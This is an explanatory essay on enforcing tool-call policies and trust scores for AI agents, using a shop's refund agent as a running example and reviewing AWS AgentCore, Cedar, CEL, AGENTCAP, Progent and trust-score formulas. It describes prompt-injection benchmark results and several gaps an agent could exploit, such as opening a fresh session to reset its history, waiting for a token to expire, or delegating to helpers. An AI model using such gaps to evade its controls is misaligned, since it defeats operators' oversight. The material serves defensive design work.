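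### The session and its empty start

The gateway's history covers one session. The caller chooses a session ID and sends it with each request, and the gateway combines that ID with the caller's verified identity. No condition can look back further than 24 hours, and AWS deletes older events. The kettle rule therefore can't stop a second refund two days after the first. "One refund per order" has no time limit, so the payment service should keep the record of refunds.

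A new session ID starts with an empty history. AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation, so a customer who receives $40 could open a new chat and get another $40. AWS says a limit on calls per session is "not a security control against a determined caller". The risk depends on who picks the ID. The model can't change an ID that the shop's software derives from the order number, but an agent may be able to change the ID if it can run code that calls the gateway directly.

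When an agent's history is empty, a prerequisite, such as a required earlier approval, still blocks the call, but a cap, such as a ban on repetition, allows it. The shop should therefore be more careful about sessions when it writes caps than when it writes prerequisites.

Using one session ID for a whole day's work would let the shop enforce daily limits. But the gateway handles only one authorisation request at a time per session, so AWS advises keeping sessions narrow. Sharing an ID among the twenty support agents wouldn't combine their histories if each signs in under its own identity. Calls that pass from one agent to another inside AgentCore keep the original caller and session, as long as everything runs in one AWS account and Region.

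According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a temporal policy also erases the history, because it ends the active sessions and each agent has to start a new, empty one. If an administrator lowers the daily cap at three in the afternoon, every agent gets a fresh allowance for the rest of the day. AWS also limits each engine to 25 temporal policies. Two for each of the twenty support agents would exceed that limit, so the shop would have to write rules that cover the agents together.

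AWS's launch post and documentation differ on how the gateway handles a request with no session ID. According to the launch post, the gateway generates an ID, which would give each such call an empty history. According to the documentation, the gateway does not generate one, and it rejects the request if the engine contains a temporal policy. Rejecting the request is the safe behaviour, and a company should test that its gateway does so.

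### What Dogwood adds to Cedar

Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. InfoQ reports that the Dogwood interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the event history, puts the result into a field of the request's context, and lets Cedar make the decision. The shop's `history.refunds_for_order` works the same way, except that with Dogwood the policy author describes the fact and no developer has to write the counter.

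Cedar's tools for comparing two versions of a policy don't support temporal conditions, so the shop couldn't use them on its rules about sequences. AWS gives this limitation as its reason for creating a separate language. A company that wants both the comparison tools and temporal conditions could keep its amount and recipient limits in plain Cedar and put only the rules about sequences in Dogwood. Evaluation may also slow down as the event log grows.

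Dogwood is open source, but AWS intended the interpreter it released in August for trying out the language, not for production. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses the language. Dogwood policies are only as reliable as the log they depend on, which needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

### Following influence through a graph

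A session log puts events in order, but an earlier event did not necessarily influence a later one. Suppose a second agent, `courier-1`, writes the damage reports from a list that the warehouse sends it. If `support-7` reads a customer's record at 10:00 and `courier-1` emails the courier at 10:01, a rule applied to their shared log would block the email, even though `courier-1` never received the record.

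Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, store events as a graph instead. An arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second: from a tool's result to the agent that read it, for example, or from a message to its recipient's next action. They write policies in Datalog, a database language whose rules can refer to themselves. In the shop's terms:

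```
CarriesRecord(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
CarriesRecord(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), CarriesRecord(f).
Deny(a) :- CourierEmail(a), CarriesRecord(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks the lookup's result, the second passes the mark along every arrow, and the third denies any marked email. No path leads from the record to the email by `courier-1`, so the email goes out. If `support-7` had first sent `courier-1` a message, the message would have carried the mark.

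The message would carry the mark even if it contained only a parcel number, because the graph records possible influence rather than content. The graph adds little for a single agent, because everything the agent has read comes before its next action. Any email it sends after a lookup therefore carries the mark, whatever the email contains.

Missing events are dangerous because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If the monitoring software fails to record the lookup, the `Deny` rule doesn't apply. A rule that denies an action *without* a recorded approval is safer, because a missing record blocks the action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the system of Palumbo and colleagues was as secure as an existing information-flow defence, and its agents completed substantially more tasks.

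### One limit, two buyers

The shop decides to replace the kettle and authorises `support-7` to buy one from a supplier. The agent delegates the purchase to two helpers and gives each a limit of one. Each helper keeps to its limit and buys one kettle, so the shop ends up with two. Zhou and Zhang use a purchase like this to show that correct limits on each agent don't ensure that the task as a whole stays within its limit.

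The helpers need a shared count of what remains. But a shared count fails too if reading it and lowering it are separate steps:

| Event | Check first, reserve later | Check and reserve in one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helper A asks | Count is 1, so A may buy | Count goes from 1 to 0, so A may buy |
| Helper B asks | Count is still 1, so B may buy | Count is 0, so B may not buy |
| Purchases go ahead | Two kettles | One kettle |

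In the middle column, B's check falls between A's check and A's reservation. A database can close the gap with one statement:

```
UPDATE grants SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE grant_id = 'kettle-4417' AND remaining >= 1;
```

The database applies the two helpers' statements one after the other. The second statement changes nothing, so the enforcement point refuses that helper's purchase. A CEL condition can only read the count, so the host has to make the reservation before it forwards the call.

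Even a single buyer can exceed the limit by retrying an order. If one supplier doesn't answer, the agent may order from another, where ordinary duplicate detection fails because the second supplier has no earlier request identifier to compare. Even the first supplier would miss a repeat order that had a new identifier. The host should therefore tie the identifier to the task, here one kettle for this ticket, and not let the model generate a new one for each call.

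The reservation helps even when the identifiers fail. While the first purchase is uncertain, its kettle remains reserved and the count stays at 0, so the enforcement point also refuses a purchase from the second supplier. Likewise, if a $40 refund times out under a $40 limit, the full amount stays reserved and the agent can't issue two $20 refunds. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block the retry, but it wouldn't reveal whether the first purchase went through. Someone has to ask the supplier, and the customer has to wait for the answer before getting a kettle.

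## Whether a written policy says what was meant

The private-banking rule that AWS published with its logic reversed would permit trades when it should stop them, even on an engine with no bugs. A policy protects a company only if the engine evaluates each rule correctly, the rule expresses what its author intended, and that intention covers the danger.

Evaluation is probably the smallest of the three risks for a policy author, at least with Cedar. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), AWS wrote a mathematical model of Cedar's engine, proved properties of that model, and tests it against the Rust code that runs. The model is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (AWS, *Lean Into Verified Software Development*). The running code could still differ from the model in a way the tests miss.

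Preventing the danger itself is hardest, and sometimes no rule about tool calls can do it. The shop's refund rule can work exactly as intended and still pay a customer who lied about a broken kettle. Most recent work is on the intermediate step of turning an intention into a rule.

### What a solver can prove

A test tries a few requests. A solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can cover all of them at once. Suppose the shop wants a manager's approval to lift the $50 cap, and someone edits the refund rule:

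```
args.amount > 0.0 && args.amount <= 50.0 && agent.trust >= 0.8
  || ticket.manager_approved
```

In CEL, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so an approval now removes the trust requirement along with the cap. The verification framework for CEL from Google lets the author state a property that should always hold:

```
assume:
  - 'agent.trust < 0.8'
assert:
  - 'rule.result == false'
```

The framework searches for a request that meets the assumption and breaks the assertion, so the score must be below 0.8 and the rule must be true. The first line of the rule can't be true, because it needs a score of at least 0.8. The second line can. The solver therefore returns a counterexample, such as a score of 0.3 with `manager_approved` set to true. The author moves the brackets:

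```
args.amount > 0.0 && agent.trust >= 0.8 &&
  (args.amount <= 50.0 || ticket.manager_approved)
```

A counterexample would now need a score that is both below 0.8 and at least 0.8. No such number exists, so the property holds for every amount, score and ticket.

The proof covers only the property that somebody thought to write. It doesn't show that 0.8 is a sensible threshold, that the score reflects the agent's conduct, or that a manager set `manager_approved`. The framework returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a company's own function that it can't translate, and it explores nested data only to a depth that the user sets. Google promises that every violation the framework reports is real, but doesn't promise that it will find every violation.

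Cedar's tools have a stronger foundation, as AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports a proof that the translation from policies to formulas is correct. Some of the checks don't need a stated property, because they look for a rule whose conditions contradict each other or a `forbid` that completely cancels a `permit`. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a refund rule requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum because its author typed `&&` instead of `||`. AgentCore refuses to attach a policy set in which it detects such an error. But a cap mistakenly set at $5,000 instead of $50 passes, because it creates no logical error.

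Comparing a new version with the old one can catch that kind of slip, since the old version records what somebody wanted before. AWS gives the example of a bulk-discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The new policy permits more, including an order for 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The tool labels the change "More permissive", and the editor has to decide whether that was the aim.

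### Learning a policy from past behaviour

A company with 3,000 agents and five rules for each has 15,000 rules. If each rule takes ten minutes to write and check, the full set takes 2,500 hours, which is more than one person works in a year. A change to a tool can then require hundreds of the rules to be reviewed again. Templates solve this when the agents' rules differ only in their numbers, as with the shop's twenty support agents. When agents have different jobs, a person or a program still has to produce the rules.

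One option is to record what an agent normally does and permit only that. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a research assistant and an IT-support system, recording 60 ordinary runs of each. The software grouped similar inputs, used a language model to help turn each group into a text pattern, and noted which tool calls followed which. It then allowed only calls that matched a pattern and came in a recorded order. In tests, it caught 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 ordinary ones.

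A policy learned from past behaviour may not match what was intended, because it permits any misuse that occurred during recording and forbids legitimate cases that did not occur. If no customer asked for a refund of more than $38 while the shop was recording, a learned limit could block the refund for the $40 kettle. Too few recordings can also make a policy too permissive. From ten samples, Abaev and colleagues' software produced a pattern for a file-writing tool that accepted almost any text.

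The paper's printed example also permits more than its caption describes. According to the caption, the policy limits an agent to text files in two folders, `Cars` and `AI`. But the pattern has a third alternative, `[^\s]*`, which matches any path without a space, so the agent could also read `./HR/salaries.txt`. A reviewer who checks only the caption would approve the policy without noticing the extra access.

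### Drafting from a document

A language model can instead draft the policy from a written requirement. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave leading models one attempt at each of 375 requirements and checked the results with Cedar's solver. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements but passed every check on only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed every check on 30.7%. A smaller model that they trained on the solver's feedback passed every check on only 46.9%.

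In one of their examples, a finance manager may pay invoices only in business hours, and each invoice must already be approved unless the manager is on the company's own network. The network exception should remove only the approval requirement. If the drafter writes the exception as a separate rule, it also removes the business-hours limit. This is the same mistake as the missing brackets in the shop's rule, and just as hard to spot by reading.

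A drafting model does better with a checker, and Mondl and colleagues use two. Cedar's tools reject drafts with bad syntax, unknown fields or contradictions, and other language-model calls compare the draft with the source text. The drafting model revises until the policy passes. The medical-records policy they translated has 88 rules, and another team had programmed only 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed runs that had already passed through those hand-written safeguards. The generated rules, together with some that a model had copied from the tool server's code, blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones.

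Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of broader coverage. But the rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before it writes anything. Those may be good rules for a hospital. Without a measure of how many useful tasks the agent can still complete, though, a high block rate can mean either that the policy protects patients or that the agent can't work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way.

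AutoCedar, the system of Vatsa and colleagues, settles the intention before anyone drafts the policy. A model breaks the requirements into small statements, each in Cedar and each tied to a sentence in the document. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves the statements one by one. Software then combines them into a floor, which holds the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which holds the most it may allow:

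floor ⊆ allowed(P) ⊆ ceiling

Here allowed(P) is the set of requests that the draft policy P permits. Suppose the shop's floor and ceiling both consist of refunds up to $50 on the ticket's own order. A draft that doesn't check the order exceeds the ceiling, and the solver returns an example, such as a $40 refund on another customer's order. The software passes this example to the drafting model and tells it to tighten the policy. A draft that refuses every refund falls below the floor, so the software tells the model to loosen it. The model can't change the floor or the ceiling.

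When Vatsa and colleagues supplied the bounds, AutoCedar found a policy within them for all 221 tasks in their benchmark, in fewer than three attempts on average. Deriving the bounds from text is harder. In 200 such cases with an independently built reference policy, AutoCedar matched the reference exactly in 178, while the same model without AutoCedar matched it in 132. Three runs didn't finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the bounds were wrong. In 16 of those 19, the floor required the policy to allow something the reference denied.

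The remaining errors are therefore in the statement of intention. They are easier to find there, because a reviewer can compare one short statement with one sentence more easily than a whole policy with a whole document. The reviewer still has to pay attention. If a statement about refunds tests only whether the recipient is a customer, and not whether they are the customer on that ticket, no later check will detect the mistake. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with people doing this review.

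### Drafting for each task

A document describes the job as a whole, but the permissions a support agent needs change from ticket to ticket. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. In the shop, the first policy for a ticket might allow only `read_ticket`. The ticket mentions a broken kettle, so the model proposes adding `lookup_customer`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The lookup returns the customer's address, and the model proposes restricting `send_email` to that address.

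A solver compares each proposal P′ with the current policy P. If

allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P),

the update only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update needs approval. If a line hidden in the ticket persuades the model to add an outside address, the solver flags the change, however convincing the line was. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

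On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore contributed nothing to these results, which measure how well a model drafts policies for a task. With only the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded.

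Only 6% of updates needed approval, but even a small number of requests may not get careful answers. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. They instead use a separate model to decide whether the user's request needs the missing permission. ToolFence also checks where an argument came from, so it allows a payment to the account in the user's chosen bill but not the same payment to an account from another message. With Qwen3-max, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to 0%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 2 percentage points.

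Tasks that depend on outside text are harder. *ActGov* (2026) describes the benchmark AgentDyn as having many tasks in which the agent must take the target of an action from outside content while ignoring malicious instructions in the same content. For example, a supplier's email might give a new delivery address, which a policy drafted from the user's request alone could not include.

Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If `support-7` may order a replacement kettle from any approved supplier, a web page can steer it to the most expensive supplier, and every policy discussed so far allows the purchase.

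### A policy language with trust built in

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put ordinary rules and a trust score into one policy. Their system gives an agent no standing permissions. For each call the agent requests a capability, a signed token that covers one action on one resource for a short time, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. A policy for the shop could contain these blocks:

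```
grant issue_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "shop/refunds"
  intent: [settle_complaint]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [lookup_customer]
  ttl: 60s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [refunds]
  bound_params: [order_id]
}
deny_combination no_leak { customer_data + courier_email }
delegation support_to_buyer {
  from: type(support)
  to: type(buyer)
  max_depth: 1
  require: attenuate_only
}
on_trust agent below 0.3 { revoke: all  sandbox: true }
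```

The grant block gives an agent a refund token if its score is at least 0.8, it already holds a token for `lookup_customer`, and it declares an intent from the list. The token lasts one minute and covers one call. The declared intent ties the token to one purpose, but it doesn't prove the agent's motives because the model supplies it. `bound_params` requires the order number to appear in a source that the policy's author has marked as trusted. If the number appears only in the customer's message, the system refuses.

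The grant has no field for a maximum amount; `budget` counts calls, not dollars. The shop could require the amount to match a trusted field, such as the order's price, but it would have to set its $50 cap outside the grant.

The exclusion block stops an agent from holding a permission for customer data and one for emailing the courier at the same time. If an expired token doesn't count as holding a permission, the agent can look up a customer, wait a minute for the token to expire, and then get the email permission with the customer's record still in its context.

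The delegation block lets a support agent pass a permission to a buying agent. The buying agent gets the same action and resource, and its time limit and number of calls can't exceed the support agent's. These limits apply to each buying agent separately and don't cap their total, so by themselves they wouldn't stop two buying agents from each buying a kettle.

The trust block withdraws all permissions and isolates the agent once its score drops below 0.3. Refused requests and abnormal results lower the score.

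A fifth kind of block, the workflow, lists the permissions a legitimate task needs. It has no effect while the agent runs. Before deployment, an analyser reads it together with the other blocks to find rules that conflict. Suppose the shop adds `customer_data + refunds` to its exclusions so that agents with access to personal records can't move money. A refund requires a lookup, which puts the agent in the `customer_data` group. The exclusion then forbids the refund, so no agent can ever issue one, even though each rule looks sensible by itself.

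Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made this mistake in their own customer-service policy, which has eight permissions and 28 possible pairs. The analyser found that no agent could ever obtain `delete_customer`, because its prerequisite conflicted with an exclusion. They corrected a similar pattern in their banking policy. It is safe if no agent can delete a customer, but the same error in a refund rule would stop the shop's work.

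### What AGENTCAP's benchmarks measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran agents with and without AGENTCAP on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, which tests for harmful actions and data theft. They also ran 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and 51 that they built from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in completed ordinary tasks |
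| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The security gains are far too large to be due to chance. The losses are less certain, since 3.1 points is three tasks out of 97 and 7.2 points is seven. Each figure comes from a single run, and another run could easily differ by a few tasks. Palumbo and colleagues, by comparison, ran every configuration on AgentDojo five times.

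With GPT-4o, the attacks that still succeeded fall into three groups. Some changed only what the agent wrote, for example by making it tell the user something false, and no check on tool calls can stop these. Some used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came in through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The last two groups exploit gaps in the policy, which remain when a company changes models. No attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4, which means that it never carried out an attack that those gaps would have allowed.

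The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would study the policy and look for an unlabelled field. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test tried a single attack template on Progent, which withstood it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same 949 cases with GPT-4o. Attack success was about the same, but Progent's agents completed fewer tasks. Their completion rate was 68.04% compared with 78.35% without attacks, and 59.64% compared with 74.88% under attack. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

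The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each task, while Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's by hand. They froze their policies before the evaluation and didn't tailor them to particular attacks, but they wrote them from the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. A shop wouldn't have that advantage, since it can't read next month's tickets before it writes its policy. So 78.35% is probably close to the best that hand-written rules can do here, and we can learn little from it about how much work it would take to write them for thousands of agents.

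It is also unclear what the trust score contributed. AGENTCAP checks intents, argument sources, prerequisites, exclusions and trust together, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao never ran the benchmarks with the score switched off. They varied the score's settings in a separate test, but measured how many abnormal events it took to isolate an agent, not whether isolation prevented any harm. By default an agent starts at 0.8, exactly the score the banking policy requires for a payment, so one refused call removes its permission to make payments. This may have stopped some attacks on their second try, and may also account for some of the lost tasks. The results are good evidence for checking every tool call against a policy outside the model, but they don't show that lowering a trust score makes an agent safer.

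## What a trust score is and how it is computed

Under AGENTCAP, a new agent has a trust score of 0.8 before it has made a single call. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for naming and scoring agents, starts every agent at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Neither number reflects anything the agent has done. A trust score becomes informative only when software records the agent's conduct and a formula turns that record into a number:

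score = g(h)

Here h is the list of recorded outcomes for one agent identity, and g is the formula that computes the score from that list. Different formulas can produce very different scores from the same record, so the meaning of a rule such as `agent.trust >= 0.8` depends on g.

### Identity, data, risk and permission

People also use "trust" for four other things, and confusing them with conduct can give an agent the wrong permissions.

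The first is confidence in the agent's identity. A valid certificate shows that `support-7` sent a refund call, even if the agent leaked ten customer records that morning. AgentMesh mixes identity and conduct in one place. An agent normally needs 500 points for the "standard" tier, but only 400 in a handshake, the exchange in which two agents prove their identities to each other. Microsoft says it lowered the threshold intentionally because the agent has already passed a cryptographic check. An agent with 450 points is therefore "probationary" in its own record and "standard" to the other agent in the handshake. The check rules out an impostor, but it is unrelated to why the agent lost the points.

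The trustworthiness of the data in an agent's context is also separate from the agent's trust score, and the CEL draft rates it in its own field. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for controlling how information moves through agent systems, assigns one trust level to each agent and another to each piece of information. An agent may read information less trusted than itself, but it may not act on that information until a verifier has checked it.

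Risk depends on what an action could do, so a $40 refund and an export of the customer list carry different risks even if the same agent requests both. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source system for scoring and auditing agents, computes a static risk score from an agent's configuration, including its tools, and a separate score from its misbehaviour. The operator's dashboard adds the two. An agent with powerful tools and no misbehaviour (60 + 0) gets the same total as a weaker agent that has misbehaved often (30 + 30), so an operator needs to see both scores.

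A rule has to connect a trust score to a permission, which Zhou and Zhang define as a unit of policy for one specific allowed operation. For example, Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for AgentMesh, has a rule that denies write operations to agents with scores below 700.

Such rules also need a safe default for a missing score. When AgentMesh can't look up an agent's score, it uses 500. Microsoft lists this under "fail closed", which means that a failure should lead to a refusal. But AgentMesh generally permits actions at 500, so an agent whose score had dropped to 250 could regain its permissions whenever the lookup failed.

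### From marketplaces to zero trust

Trust scores come from reputation systems, which collect ratings of past dealings so that strangers can decide whether to deal with each other. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) lists online shopping and community sites as common uses. Trust-based access control uses the same idea for permissions, but the enforcement point applies a threshold to the score automatically, whereas a buyer who sees a seller's rating can still use their own judgement.

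NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* includes scoring in its guidance on zero trust, an approach to security in which being inside the company's network does not automatically grant access. The policy engine grants or denies a request using a process called the trust algorithm. This process can draw on the request, records about the person or program, the state of the device, the resource's requirements and reports of current threats.

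A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if every listed condition holds. A score-based algorithm weights its inputs, combines them into a confidence level and compares the result with the threshold for the requested resource. A low score can limit access instead of blocking it, for example by allowing a file to be read but not changed. NIST allows a company to set the weights itself or use a vendor's proprietary formula.

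The algorithm may or may not consider history. According to SecurityWeek, judging each request alone is fast but can miss an attack that stays within the user's role, while including recent activity makes stolen credentials easier to spot. NIST's score is broader than a trust score as defined here, because an outdated operating system can lower it without any misconduct. The shop's refund rule combines criteria with scoring, because one of the criteria on its list is a score.

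### A moving average over five dimensions

AgentMesh scores five aspects of an agent's conduct, which Microsoft calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Source of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Decisions by the policy engine |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Use of token and computing budgets |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether the recipient accepts the work |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries |
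| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Success of handshakes with other agents |

Each recorded event produces a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). The software updates the dimension with an exponential moving average, which mixes the old value with the new signal. With AgentMesh's smoothing factor of 0.1 and a dimension that runs from 0 to 100, the update is:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (100 × signal)

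A dimension starts at 50, so one compliant call raises it to 55 and a second to 59.5. One violation lowers a dimension at 100 to 90. The latest 22 signals make up about 90% of the value, so a month-old violation by a busy agent has almost no effect. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses the same kind of average for agents on a blockchain and can blacklist an agent's key when its score falls too low.

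Microsoft requires the five weights to sum to 1 but gives no formula for combining the dimensions. A weighted sum is the natural reading, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale:

total = 10 × (0.25C + 0.15R + 0.20Q + 0.25S + 0.15H)

The letters stand for the dimensions in the order of the table. An agent that scores zero on policy compliance and 100 on every other dimension has a total of 750. This puts it in the "trusted" tier (700 to 899), and the tutorial's rule would let it write. If its compliance score were 60, which corresponds to failing about four policy checks in ten, its total would be 900, the minimum for the highest tier, "verified partner". The tutorial's first rule allows verified partners to do anything, with no further conditions.

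In any weighted average, cheap and fast work can make up for violations, so the weakness isn't limited to the unlikely case of an agent that breaks every rule while keeping a perfect security record. A floor, meaning a minimum score for a component, prevents this. For example, *AgentAudit* (2026) caps an agent's total at 30 out of 100 if its security score is critically low.

Microsoft's own Rust code, in *reward_support.rs*, computes the total as a plain average of the dimensions that have received a signal so far, instead of the weighted sum. Under this method, the agent with zero compliance gets 800 instead of 750. A new agent that makes five compliant calls, with no other signals, gets 705, which is "trusted". If it then passes its first security check, its score falls to 627, because the security dimension enters the average at 55. With the weighted sum and unused dimensions left at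 50, the same five calls would give 551, which is only "standard".

KYA subtracts points instead of averaging. Its scheme, Know Your Principal (KYP), scores people, agents and service accounts the same way. Each starts at 50 out of 100 and loses 2 points for a refusal because it lacks the right role, 3 for trying to use a tool outside the agent's list, 10 for leaking data and 15 for trying to reach another customer organisation's data. A score is trusted from 75, neutral from 40, risky from 15 and blocked below that. A new agent is therefore still neutral after one leak, at 40, and blocked after four, at 10.

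Under KYP, good work doesn't restore the points an agent loses for a leak, though points return with time. Quadri lists no event that adds points, so an agent can rise from 50 to "trusted" only through that recovery, if at all. KYP also counts violations regardless of how much work the agent does. Without recovery, an agent with 20 refusals in 10,000 calls drops to 10 and loses its access, while one with 5 refusals in 10 calls stays neutral at 40.

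### Counting successes and violations

A score based on rates avoids that problem. Suppose an agent has s clean outcomes and f violations. The Beta estimate of its chance of behaving well next time is:

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The formula starts from a uniform prior, the assumption that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before there is any evidence. This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary violation to each agent's record, so a new agent scores 0.5. The score is a posterior mean, the average of the possible success rates weighted by how likely each one is given the evidence. Jøsang and Ismail built a reputation system on this formula in 2002, and *MiniRep* (2026) uses that system as a baseline for combining the answers of AI agents that debate each other.

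SAFEFLOW gives an agent access to more sensitive information if the Beta estimate computed from the agent's last 100 operations exceeds 0.98. If all operations count equally, 48 clean outcomes in a row give 49/50, which is exactly 0.98, so the agent needs a 49th to qualify. With one violation in the window, it needs 98 clean outcomes. With two, it can't qualify until one of them drops out of the window.

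SAFEFLOW weights each operation by the sensitivity of the information involved. The formula has two constants that Li and Zou's team do not specify, so whoever sets them has great influence over which agents gain access. If a sensitive operation counts as 10, five clean ones are enough for promotion. If a routine operation counts as 0.1, even 100 clean ones raise the estimate only to 0.92, and an agent that does only routine work is never promoted.

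Even an agent with a score of 0.98 is likely to commit a violation over a long run of actions. Under the same model, after s clean outcomes and no violations, the chance that the next n are all clean is (s + 1) / (s + n + 1). An agent with 49 clean outcomes, which scores 0.98, therefore has a 50/150, or one in three, chance of getting through the next 100 without a violation.

The Wilson lower bound is more cautious with small samples. Roughly, it is the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

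[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of outcomes, p is the share that were clean, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If every outcome was clean, the formula reduces to n / (n + z²), so 20 clean outcomes out of 20 give 20/23.84, or about 0.84. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses this bound for high-stakes decisions in software that chooses between agents' contradictory claims.

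The three estimators give quite different scores for the same behavior. The moving average below covers one dimension, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| | Moving average | Beta | Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score after 20 clean outcomes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 19 clean, then one violation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| One violation, then 19 clean | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Clean outcomes needed for 0.80 | 9 | 3 | 16 |
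| Clean outcomes needed for 0.98 | 31 | 48 | 189 |

If the shop uses the Beta estimate, its threshold of 0.8 lets a new agent issue refunds after only three clean outcomes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, addresses this by basing each tier on both a Beta score and a number of interactions. The Wilson bound already keeps the score low when an agent has few interactions, so it is the better choice for deciding when an agent may start to move money.

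The moving average responds faster to a change in an agent's behavior than a Beta estimate over the agent's whole history. A violation lowers the moving average as much after 10,000 clean outcomes as after 100. With the Beta estimate, a violation after 1,000 clean outcomes would lower the score only from 0.999 to 0.998. SAFEFLOW's window of 100 operations makes the score respond faster, but it also limits how much evidence an agent can accumulate.

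### The argument for letting the score decide

A company that ties permissions to a score relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The record of the agent's conduct is accurate.
2. Past conduct predicts future conduct.
3. Conduct on one kind of task predicts conduct on another.
4. The threshold reflects the harm at stake.

If all four hold, refusing an agent with a low score prevents more harm than it causes. The argument fails if the record is wrong or the agent's next task is unlike its earlier ones, even with a better formula.

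### An accurate record

An agent's clean record may only mean that nobody noticed its violations. In Microsoft's tutorial, every successful task automatically earns full marks for both policy compliance and quality. If `support-7` refunds a customer who lied about a broken kettle, both dimensions of its trust score rise.

Misbehavior can also be recorded against the wrong agent. When one agent delegates work and its helper misbehaves, KYA takes points from the agent that delegated, so that an agent can't keep a clean score by sending helpers to do the damage. But the helper's score stays the same, and it can go on working for others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, says a reliable agent could lose its reputation by carrying out a malicious person's instructions. Outsiders who can write to the record can also fake it. *Can Trustless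 Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry of agents on three blockchains and found that fabricating or destroying a reputation there costs at most a few cents in the median case.

The best reply is to restrict the evidence that can change a score. Jlassi and colleagues change an agent's score only after someone other than the agent has judged the outcome, and they ignore the agent's own statements of confidence. This stops an agent from raising its score by praising itself, but the score still won't reflect harm that the judge misses. A log of refused calls is also unreliable evidence if the policy that refused them is wrong. Under AWS's reversed banking rule, for example, the log would have recorded violations by agents that traded just after speaking to their adviser.

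### Past and future conduct

The Beta and Wilson formulas assume that each of an agent's actions has the same independent chance of going wrong, but attacks don't follow that pattern. Suppose `support-7` obeys every injected instruction it reads, and one ticket in 1,000 contains one. It would still have a 95% chance (0.999⁴⁹) of handling 49 tickets without incident and passing SAFEFLOW's test. Its clean record would mostly show that its customers had been honest. The agent may also switch to a new model, and its record would then partly reflect the old model's behavior.

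The score doesn't have to predict every failure to be useful. An agent that breaks a rule in one action out of 20 has only an 8% chance of 49 clean outcomes in a row, so the same test catches agents that break rules often quite well.

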